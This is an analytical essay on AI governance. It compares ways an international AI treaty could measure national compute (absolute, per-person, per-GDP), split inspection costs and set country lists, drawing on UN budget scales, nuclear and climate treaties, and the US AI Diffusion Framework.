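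How far a country lags in AI depends on the skill tested and the benchmark used. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found it well behind those models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months between open and closed models on private benchmarks, but only four to six months on public ones, which developers can prepare for.

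### Whether the short lag is surprising

A tenfold compute gap and a seven-month lag can describe the same situation, because effective compute grows so fast. If both countries improve at the same rate,

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the compute is ten months behind. With Ho's tenfold efficiency gains, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year and the lag would be seven months. If training runs stopped growing and efficiency improved threefold a year, the same follower would be 25 months behind.

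For sharing out duties, how the gap between countries is expressed matters more than what caused it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). If the two countries split a bill in proportion to performance, China would pay about 49%. If they split it in proportion to compute, at a US-to-China ratio of 10 to 1, China would pay 9%, though neither share is based on risk.

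### Ways round a shortage of compute

Part of China's catch-up comes from sources other than Chinese chips and engineering. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. They argue that the important question for an agreement to slow down is how the gap would change if American developers slowed. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, it would slow too.

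Rented compute probably explains little of the lag by itself. Counting chips by user instead of location lowers the American lead from about 11 to 1 to about 8 to 1. With effective compute growing 50-fold a year, that difference equals about one month of growth.

Distillation could save far more compute. Ho describes an early demonstration in which a small model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. The committee chairs say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Their report, which argues for restrictions on Chinese AI, does not establish how many months of lag this removed. Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation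 as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

Published research spreads efficiency gains openly, though less than it used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), new methods now reach competitors mostly through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent discovery. Chinese developers still publish a good deal, so they may be sharing more methods than they receive.

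Someone who uses an open-weight model doesn't need the compute to train one. The committee chairs' report describes attacks in September and October on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to press accounts it cites, the attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker needed only enough compute to run the model, so the attacker's country could have had almost no training compute. The report adds that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

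### Why more compute still gives a lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that rising efficiency makes existing abilities more widely available, but argue that large amounts of compute still matter. They distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect lets every developer, including those with the largest budgets, reach a higher level for the same money.

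Suppose a dangerous ability appears above a certain level of performance. A developer with a very large budget reaches that level first. As efficiency improves, a medium-sized company reaches it, and finally an individual. By then the largest developer has newer abilities that nobody else has. It can use them to build defences, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should focus oversight on the largest developers and prepare for dangerous abilities before they spread.

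This argument supports compute shares better than it supports fixed thresholds. If all developers become three times as efficient, each country's share of effective compute stays the same, and the country with the most compute should still meet new dangers first. The record since 2023 fits this prediction for countries, because the frontier models all came from the United States. It fits less well for companies, as the comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4 shows.

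The argument is weaker where an ability has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger compute budget no longer gives a useful lead. If a model good enough to help design a pathogen is already as dangerous as such a model can be, better models would not extend the leader's advantage. They may not provide a defence either, because even a more capable model might not find a cure for a pathogen that a weaker one helped design.

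Some dangerous models may also need little compute from the start. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period. The follower need not wait for efficiency gains if the leader publishes a model's weights or a spy steals them. The period for preparing defences against Mythos's hacking skills lasted about five months.

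If a small country's duties depend on its share of the world's compute, they can shrink while its ability to train a dangerous model grows. A country with 0.1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had about 22,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train a model better than Grok 4 after two years. If the world's chip stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the country's share would fall below 0.01% over the same period.

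### Correcting for efficiency

A treaty could lower its threshold by a fixed factor each year, but the parties would first have to agree on the factor. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 2.3 × 10^25 by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate and to 10^24 by Ho's, which is less compute than DeepSeek-V3 was trained with. A lower threshold also covers more harmless models and is harder to check. If it were cut to a third each year, a 100-day training run at the threshold would need fewer than 10,000 H100s after about one year, and software that searches satellite images already misses sites smaller than that.

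Effective compute is FLOP multiplied by a measure of algorithmic efficiency. Counting it instead of FLOP would change countries' shares only if their developers differed in efficiency. If the United States had ten times China's compute but Chinese developers were twice as efficient, China's share of the two countries' total would rise from 9% to 17%. Other states could not check the multiplier, because the methods behind it are trade secrets and its size depends on the baseline. Analysts could infer it from a model's test scores and training compute, but they would need a reliable compute figure, and a developer that used distillation would look more efficient than it was. If test scores measured ability well enough for this, analysts could use them directly instead of effective compute.

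Capability tests measure what a model can do, and a rival can run them on open models without permission. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers. To check its setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, then ran its own tests. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

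Turning such results into a national figure would be difficult. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 93%, but on a test of writing exploits they scored 21% and 57%. If a treaty used an average of many easy tests, the countries would look equal. Tests of particular dangers would be more useful. The parties could attach duties to the results without calculating each country's share, for example by requiring stronger security for any model that can build exploits unaided.

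Closed models are much harder for a rival to test. For its comparison, CAISI used versions of American models with some safeguards switched off, which required the developers' cooperation. Beijing could test only the public versions, which may refuse dangerous tasks, and not models that companies kept for internal use. Under a treaty that relied on tests without guaranteeing access, Chinese open models would therefore be tested more thoroughly than American closed ones, which would give Chinese developers a reason to stop publishing their weights. The parties could let a joint team test closed models on the developer's premises, but they would have to agree on the questions and keep them secret from developers on both sides.

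## Absolute, per-person and per-GDP measures

Once negotiators have chosen a unit of compute, they still have to decide whether to compare countries' totals or to divide them by population or GDP. The three options are:

1. absolute share = the country's compute ÷ the world's compute
2. compute per person = the country's compute ÷ its population
3. compute per unit of GDP = the country's compute ÷ its GDP

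A country's absolute share of compute indicates how much of the world's AI hazard it could create. Compute per person bears on how much each citizen benefits from AI, or is entitled to benefit. Compute per unit of GDP shows how much a country invests in AI relative to the size of its economy. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes this last kind of comparison, putting the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute in 2026 at $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP. *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (Raffel, 2026) plots the capacity of countries' public clusters against GDP to compare their investment in AI research.

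### The American lead under each measure

According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. In round figures for 2025, the United States had 340 million people and a GDP of $31 trillion. China had 1.4 billion people and a GDP of $19.5 trillion at market exchange rates, or $41 trillion at purchasing power parity, which allows for the lower prices of many goods and services in China. The American lead per person is therefore

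(72 ÷ 10) × (1,400 million ÷ 340 million) ≈ 30.

The table applies the two shares to a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents. The ratios would be the same for a stock of any size.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |
| H100-equivalents per 1,000 people | 47 | 1.6 | About 30 to 1 |
| H100-equivalents per $1 billion of GDP, market rates | 510 | 113 | About 4.5 to 1 |
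| H100-equivalents per $1 billion of GDP, purchasing power | 510 | 54 | About 9.5 to 1 |

The American lead per unit of GDP differs by a factor of two depending on whether GDP is converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity. Market rates are better for judging what a country can afford, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing equipment costs about the same everywhere, and an international inspectorate would presumably charge in dollars. Purchasing power parity is better for comparing how much each economy produces.

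China has 17% of the world's people but 10% of its compute, which puts it below the world average per person. A treaty that exempted countries below that average would exempt China, even though it has the second-largest stock of AI chips.

### Where the world's AI compute is

Most countries have very little AI compute by any measure. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins searched the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023 for regions (groups of linked data centres) where customers could rent Nvidia's AI chips. They found 101 such regions in 30 countries. China had 27 and the United States 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The paper calls countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with older chips better suited to inference the "Compute South", and those with no such regions "Compute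 Deserts".

The same researchers later repeated the census with three European companies added. They found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only such country in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The 2023 census had also listed Argentina, Chile and Peru, each with a single region offering the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Whether a country is included may therefore depend on how old a chip the analyst counts.

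Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people and 15% of its GDP, but only 1% of the capacity of the 500 leading supercomputers, according to the World Bank's *Compute*.

A small country that hosts data centres for its neighbours can rank far above large countries on per-person measures. The table divides each region's 2023 figure by its population.

| Country | Regions with AI chips | Share of the world's regions | Regions per 10 million people |
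|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 5% | 8.5 |
| United States | 22 | 22% | 0.66 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1% | 0.29 |
| China | 27 | 27% | 0.19 |
| India | 3 | 3% | 0.02 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Singapore has the most regions per person, 13 times as many as the United States. However, the census counted regions, not chips, and the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought American regions probably held more chips of any given type. The census also left out Google's TPUs and companies' private clusters. The ranking is also fragile because the counts are small. Only nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. Eight were American and one was Dutch, so a ranking based only on H100 regions would put the Netherlands first per person.

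One large project can greatly raise a small country's per-person figure. The DayOne site in Johor has an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, which amounts to less than 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. It gives Malaysia about 17 H100-equivalents for every 1,000 people, ten times China's figure. The United Arab Emirates had no AI chips in the 2023 census, but the campus planned in Abu Dhabi would provide nearly two H100-equivalents for each of the country's 11 million residents, about 40 times the American figure for 2025.

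### The case for absolute totals

A pathogen designed with the help of AI would be just as deadly if it came from a country of 6 million people as from one of 1.4 billion. The compute needed to make a dangerous model does not depend on population either. In both countries, 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can complete a training run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The abandoned US diffusion rule used an absolute limit. Each country in its middle tier could import about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if it aligned with American chip controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). American cloud companies could bring in more under a separate authorisation. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* lists India and Singapore among the countries affected. The basic limit would have allowed Singapore about 8,300 H100s per million people and India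 34. Asia Times reported that the Trump administration considered the rule too broad and too hard to enforce.

India could fairly object that it needs more chips than Singapore for hospitals, schools and ordinary business. This objection is serious for a cap on all chips but much weaker for a limit on large training runs, since a country doesn't need more frontier models just because it has more people. If inspectors could distinguish ordinary uses from others, negotiators could address most of the objection by exempting ordinary uses from the cap instead of setting the cap per person.

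Absolute totals also depend on who counts as one party. In the second cloud census, the European Union had 27 regions with AI chips, one more than the United States. If its member states signed a treaty separately, they would average one region each. The danger would be the same, but each member might fall below a threshold that the EU as a whole would exceed.

### The case for per-person figures

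If AI becomes as useful as its developers expect, people in poor countries have as good a claim to it as anyone else. A treaty that froze national compute at present levels would leave them far behind. The World Bank finds that the United States has 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. These are mostly ordinary servers, but AI chips are at least as concentrated. Large developing countries have long made a similar argument about greenhouse gas emissions, on which they rank much lower per person than in total.

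Equal per-person entitlements would be large enough to be dangerous in populous countries. Dividing the 22 million H100-equivalents equally among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each country about 2.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. India would be entitled to 3.9 million, twice China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 and enough for more than 20 simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size. Singapore would be entitled to 16,000. An equal division might be fair, but it would not limit the largest training runs, and it would give several more countries enough chips to carry them out.

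Chips per person are also a poor measure of benefit, because people can use a model that runs in another country. Microsoft found that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 60.9% in Singapore used generative AI in 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* (2026). The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, came 24th at 28.3%. Income appears to matter more than local hardware. According to The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a strong correlation between adoption and GDP per person, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as exceptions.

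This suggests that richer countries could share the benefits by guaranteeing poorer ones access to models and cloud services, without spreading the hardware for large training runs. So far, the cloud market alone has provided poorer countries with little access. The World Bank estimates that high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, while low-income countries bought practically none. A government that relied on guaranteed access would also have to trust the supplier not to cut it off.

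*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building data centres at home does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign companies run them. A large chip stock per person is therefore weak grounds for placing heavy obligations on a host such as Malaysia, whose own people may neither control the chips nor use them much.

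### The case for GDP

The argument for using GDP is based on ability to pay, since a rich country can give up a given sum more easily than a poor one. This supports charging countries in proportion to their GDP, not by their compute per unit of GDP. If two countries have the same number of chips, the poorer one has more compute per unit of GDP, so the second method would charge it more.

Malaysia shows how large this effect could be. Its GDP is roughly $450 billion, so the Johor site alone gives it about 1,300 H100-equivalents per billion dollars of GDP, two and a half times the American figure. CNA reports that data centres there have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, which is more than a fifth of Malaysia's annual GDP. Malaysia's government could take such figures as a warning that it relies heavily on one industry, but they don't mean it can more easily pay for an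 inspectorate.

Charging by GDP itself has a different weakness, since it ignores who creates the risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI chip sites operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. All three would pay substantial sums, while a country that doubled its chip stock would pay hardly any more until its economy grew. Defenders of ability to pay can answer that these countries would also suffer in a global catastrophe and should help prevent it. That justifies some contribution from them, but charging by GDP still gives the countries with the most chips no incentive to limit their stocks.

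### How the United Nations divides its costs

The United Nations already combines the size of an economy with ability to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's share of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027. In outline, the formula works as follows:

1. It starts from gross national income, which is GDP plus net income from abroad, averaged over periods of three and six years. The conversion to dollars normally uses market exchange rates.
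2. It makes an allowance for debt.
3. It gives a discount to countries whose income per person is below the average for all members.
4. It limits each country's rate to between 0.001% and 22%, with a maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries.

The discount in the third step is

discount = 80% × (average income per person − country's income per person) ÷ average income per person.

Under the UN scale for sharing costs among members, a country with half the average income per person gets a 40% discount, and one with a fifth of the average, roughly India's position, gets 64%. Other members make up the difference. The UN Committee on Contributions, which prepares the scale, calls this adjustment essential, though it has noted other ways to set the income threshold for it.

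India therefore pays 1.106% of the budget. This is less than twice the United Arab Emirates' 0.574%, although India has about 130 times as many people. Singapore pays 0.479%, more than Malaysia's 0.326%. Malaysia has nearly six times as many people, but Singapore's GDP per person was $90,700 in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *Which Southeast Asian country ranks second globally in AI adoption*). Australia, Italy and South Korea together pay 7.2%.

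The United States pays 22% of the UN regular budget and China pays 20.004%. If the two countries split the cost of an AI inspectorate, China's share would depend heavily on the basis of the split.

| Basis for the split | China's share of the bill |
|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 12% |
| GDP at market rates | 39% |
| UN scale | 48% |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | 57% |
| Population | 80% |

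China pays more under the UN scale than it would if payments were proportional to market GDP, largely because the scale caps each country's share at 22%. The cap benefits the United States, which accounts for 27% of world GDP according to the World Bank.

A treaty could not simply apply the same ceiling to shares of compute. The ceiling would cut the US share of the bill from 72% to 22%, leaving 78% for the other members. Dividing that 78% in proportion to their compute would raise China's share from 10% to 28%, so China would be capped at 22% too. The remaining countries would then together pay 56% of the bill, although they have only 18% of the compute.

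The General Assembly also requires the scale to rest on "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". National income figures meet this requirement closely enough for members to accept them, and statisticians compile them to agreed standards. There are no such standards for measuring compute, and estimates of China's share of it range from 7% to 13%.

### Restraint and payment

A treaty has to specify which countries must be restrained and which should pay, and it can use a different measure for each. Limits on dangerous training runs should be based on absolute compute, because a discount for population or poverty would let some states create more danger than others. A poor country that could train a model capable of designing pathogens would need the same safeguards as a rich one, though the other parties could help pay for them.

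Payment leaves more room for fairness. The United Nations itself uses separate rates for peacekeeping, which it derives from the regular scale. The permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge because of their special responsibility for peace and security, and this helps to fund discounts for poorer members. An AI treaty could add a surcharge for compute in the same way, or average the two measures:

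payment share = w × share of compute + (1 − w) × share under the UN scale,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. At equal weights, China would pay about 30% of a bill split with the United States. China would want a higher w and the United States a lower one, since each additional tenth moves about 3.5% of the bill from China to the United States.

Separating the two decisions would not settle every dispute over fairness. A country that agreed not to build large clusters might ask for compensation, such as guaranteed access to other countries' models. Its population and income would be relevant to how much help it received, but not to the limit itself.

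## Fixed country lists or regularly recalculated shares

A treaty that divides duties by compute also has to specify when to measure it. With a fixed list, the parties measure compute once and write the result into an annex, and each country's duties stay the same even if its compute changes. With recalculated shares, the treaty contains a formula, and duties change as new data come in.

Many agreements combine features of fixed lists and recalculated shares. Some list countries but include a procedure for adding or removing them. Others use a set formula but apply it only on agreed review dates, so duties stay constant between reviews.

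### How fast shares move

If a country's stock of chips grows by a factor of h each year and the world's by a factor of g, then

share after t years = share today × (h ÷ g)^t.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that has 10% of it and adds nothing (h = 1) will have about 3% a year later.

A fixed limit goes out of date in the opposite direction, because more and more countries exceed it. A country below the limit will reach it after

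years to the limit = log(limit ÷ stock today) ÷ log(h).

If it starts at a tenth of the limit and grows 3.3-fold a year, it will cross the limit in just under two years.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI cautions that signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The table compares the older growth rate with the 2.6-fold growth of the past year.

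| | World stock grows 3.3-fold a year | World stock grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Country with 10% that adds nothing, after one year | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| The same country after three years | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Country with 10% that doubles its stock every year, after three years | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Time for a country growing at the world's pace to go from a tenth of a limit to the limit | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |

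No large country has stopped adding chips, so real shares have moved less than this, but they have still moved a lot. The shares below are calculated from the monthly capacity figures for known AI clusters in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026).

| Date | United States | China | European Union | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 38% | 37% | 8% | 17% |
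| December 2023 | 66% | 14% | 6% | 13% |
| July 2024 | 48% | 28% | 5% | 18% |
| November 2024 | 64% | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 4% | 10% |

From January 2022 to July 2025, China's known capacity grew 13-fold and America's 50-fold. If the two countries had agreed in January 2022 to split a bill in proportion to known capacity and never updated the shares, China would still have been paying 49% in July 2025, when it had 20% of their combined known capacity.

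A country's share also depends on the month in which it is measured. China's share rose from 16% to 23% between February and March 2024. From July to November of that year, China's capacity grew by 37%, but its share fell by seven percentage points because American capacity more than doubled.

The cluster data are incomplete, especially for China, so some of the swings may only reflect which clusters analysts found. The long-term direction is better supported, because customs data also show the American share rising and Epoch AI finds that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen.

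The trend could reverse. If every cluster in the Federal Reserve's data opened as planned, the American share of capacity outside China would fall from 86% at the end of 2025 to 54% in 2030. The 2030 figure includes projects with no stated opening date, many of which may never open, but a country list drawn up today could still be badly outdated by 2030.

### Lists and formulas in existing treaties

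Article IX of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could gain the status by rushing to test a bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state has never changed, and an amendment would need the approval of all five states that meet it. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, but either would have to give up its weapons and join as a non-nuclear state. Neither has joined, but almost every other country has, so the treaty has been durable even though its list of nuclear-weapon states is out of date.

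An AI treaty could also count chips as of a past date, to stop countries from hiding or moving them just before the count. But a list based on that date would miss countries that expand their capacity later. CSIS cites a projection that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW in 2027, so a list based on 2023 data would have treated Malaysia as a minor host.

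A procedure for updating a list of countries achieves little if each country can veto its own addition. Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention lists the industrialised countries, which took on extra duties to limit emissions. Article 4 required the parties to review the list by the end of 1998, but any change needed "the approval of the Party concerned". Malta and Cyprus asked to join Annex I after they had entered the European Union. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006 but has stayed off the list, as have South Korea and Singapore. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead required every country to set its own target.

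The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used both a category of countries and a numerical test. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay complying with the main controls by ten years if its annual consumption of the principal ozone-depleting chemicals was less than 0.3 kg per person. A country could qualify when it joined or at any later time until 1 January 1999. The parties reclassified several countries in the 1990s as consumption data came in.

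The test favoured populous countries. China, with about 1.2 billion people, could have consumed roughly 360,000 tonnes a year and still passed. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates still count as developing countries under the protocol, although all three are now rich. These oddities did limited harm because the protocol gave developing countries more time rather than a permanent exemption. They had to stop using CFCs, the best-known of the chemicals, by 2010. An AI treaty could similarly give countries with little compute a few extra years to introduce safety rules, which would make the exact boundary less important.

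The United Nations recalculates its members' budget shares every three years. China's share rose from 2.05% for 2004–2006 to 20.0% for 2025–2027, while Japan's fell from 19.5% to 6.9%. The shares followed a major shift in the world economy without a new treaty. But China's nearly tenfold rise took 21 years and seven revisions. At recent growth rates, a country that added no chips would lose nine-tenths of its compute share in about two years, before the first three-year revision was due.

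The United Nations regularly revises its members' shares of the budget, but they still bargain hard over them. In the late 1990s the US Congress agreed to pay American arrears only if the UN lowered the ceiling on any one country's share. The General Assembly cut the ceiling from 25% to 22% in December 2000, and the American businessman Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the resulting shortfall in the first year.

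### The US AI Diffusion Framework

The closest precedent in AI was a unilateral export rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers:

1. Eighteen allies could import as many advanced AI chips as they wanted.
2. About 120 countries faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.
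3. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes could get practically none.

The tiers did not depend on how much compute a country had. CSIS inferred the criteria from the list. The top tier contained close allies and countries important to the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. But Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members, were in the middle tier. CSIS concluded that the US government also wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own, and that it had ranked countries lower if chips might leak from them to China. India's tradition of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality may also have lowered their rank.

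The cap of about 50,000 H100s for each middle-tier country was a single allocation for 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait until 2028. Purchases of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents did not count towards the cap.

A company based in a middle-tier country could get more chips, though not entry to the top tier, by applying for a special status with its own limit. The limit started at about 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 and rose to 270,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027. To qualify, the company had to meet strict security requirements, show that it was cutting supply ties with China, and win the approval of four US government departments.

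CSIS pointed out that the national cap would allow fewer chips as chips became faster. Using a forecast of the speed of Nvidia's GB300, it estimated that 50,000 H100s would equal about 13,200 GB300s. At the speed in Nvidia's published specifications, the number would be about 20,000. The cap's total computing power would stay the same, but its share of the world's stock would shrink. The cap equaled 0.23% of that stock at the end of 2025, and would equal only 0.03% at the end of 2027 if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

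Single data centres exceeded the cap even sooner. According to Epoch AI, the largest in the world had twice the computing power of a middle-tier country's whole allocation when BIS issued the rule, and six times the allocation by June 2025.

The framework also contained limits that rose as companies bought more chips, unlike the fixed national caps. American companies with a general authorisation could place up to 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country, as long as they kept at least half in the United States and three quarters in the top tier. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its limit in each country would have been 350,000, seven times the host country's own cap.

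Countries in the middle tier had several reasons to object. The rule aimed to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier, including countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia that had built their plans around imported chips. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their placement bitterly because they supported US security policy. The list also put 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier and capped the other 17, although they share a single market. The European Commission expressed concern on the day of the announcement. But some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, which had previously needed a licence for every advanced chip, would have gained easier access to small quantities.

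CSIS warned that capped countries might turn to China or work together to develop their own AI. The rule also gave them a reason to favour open models, because it controlled the export of some model weights but exempted those that anyone could download.

The caps were never tested in practice. BIS had given exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, it announced that it would rescind the framework, not enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

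The United States then adopted separate measures instead of another worldwide list. In early 2026 it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that this would significantly boost China's AI capabilities, though Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips. BIS's rule on remote access followed in November 2026. The United States could make these changes alone. A treaty would have given the other parties a say, making the list harder to correct but also harder to abandon.

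### Certainty and accuracy

With a fixed list, a legislature knows exactly what it is approving. Under a formula, the US Senate would have to accept duties that might double if American companies kept building data centres. Companies also benefit from a fixed list, because a data centre takes years to plan and its owner wants to know which rules will apply when it opens.

A fixed list is easy to ratify mainly for the countries it leaves off. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate agreement that bound industrialised countries to new limits without also binding developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set targets only for countries in Annex I, and the United States never ratified it. An AI treaty that put duties only on the United States would probably fail in the same way, regardless of the compute figures.

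Regularly recalculating shares avoids basing a country's duties on its position in a single year, but it makes those duties depend partly on what other countries do. China's share can fall because American companies buy more chips or because Washington restricts chip exports to China. 何 observes that US export policy directly affects how AI capacity is distributed. Under a treaty based on shares, stricter US export controls would therefore reduce China's duties and increase America's.

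A country's share can also fall without the country becoming less dangerous. Suppose a country had 10% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or 2.2 million H100-equivalents, and then stopped buying. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold over the next year, the country's share would fall below 4%, but its chips could still complete 15 training runs of Grok 4's size at once. Recalculated shares are therefore better suited to dividing costs than to deciding who must admit inspectors or protect model weights. For those duties, the parties could list every country above a fixed number of chips and add others automatically as they reached it. They would need to review this threshold regularly, or the list would soon include countries with a single medium-sized data centre.

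### Averages, margins and who does the sums

The parties could smooth out sudden changes by averaging. In the Federal Reserve data, China's monthly share ranged from 16% to 28% during 2024 and averaged 23%. A one-year average would have removed most of the effect of choosing a particular month.

Longer averages react too slowly. China's share was 38% in December 2021, 30% in December 2022 and 14% in December 2023, which gives an average of 28%, about twice the latest figure. The parties could instead add up China's capacity on the three dates and divide it by the world's capacity added up the same way. That gives 21%, because the later totals are larger and so count for more. The parties would have to specify in the treaty which calculation to use.

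Even with averaging, countries near a threshold can repeatedly gain and lose duties. If extra duties had applied above 20%, China would have dropped below the threshold in November 2023, risen above it in March 2024 and been below it again by July 2025. Inspectors would have had little time to work before their mandate lapsed. A safety margin would prevent this. For example, if countries gained the duties above 20% but lost them only below 10%, China would have kept them throughout. The margin should be at least as wide as the uncertainty in the estimates, which put China's share of all chips between 7% and 13%.

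Recalculated shares also depend on the choice of data. Pilz and colleagues put China's share of known clusters at 15% in March 2025. The Federal Reserve's later data have no Chinese total for January to June 2025, but carrying forward the December 2024 total gives about 20%. The difference may come from newly discovered clusters or from different rules for including them. Using the higher figure would have raised China's bill by about a third.

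The UN General Assembly sets each member's share of the budget after receiving recommendations from a committee of 18 experts it elects. An AI treaty could create a similar committee, with members from the United States, China and countries that have little compute. Epoch AI has the most complete public data, but China would probably not let an American institute determine its obligations. Epoch AI also keeps revising its figures, and it updated its chip import database on 12 November, 16 days after launching it. Frequent updates help researchers, but a treaty would need to specify a cut-off date and a period for objections.

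The parties would also have to agree on the method in advance. The US rule that opened H200 sales to China raised the question of whether those sales would divert chips from American customers, but did not specify how to determine this. IFP had to devise its own test, and found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200 stocks would divert chips. Without an agreed method in a treaty, each government would probably devise a test that favoured its own side.

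Finally, the treaty would need a default in case the committee missed a deadline. Keeping the old shares in force is the simplest option, but it gives any country whose share has risen a reason to delay. In a dispute over the figures since 2022, that country would have been the United States. A provisional bill based on the committee's median estimate, with refunds once the parties agreed, would remove most of the benefit of delay.
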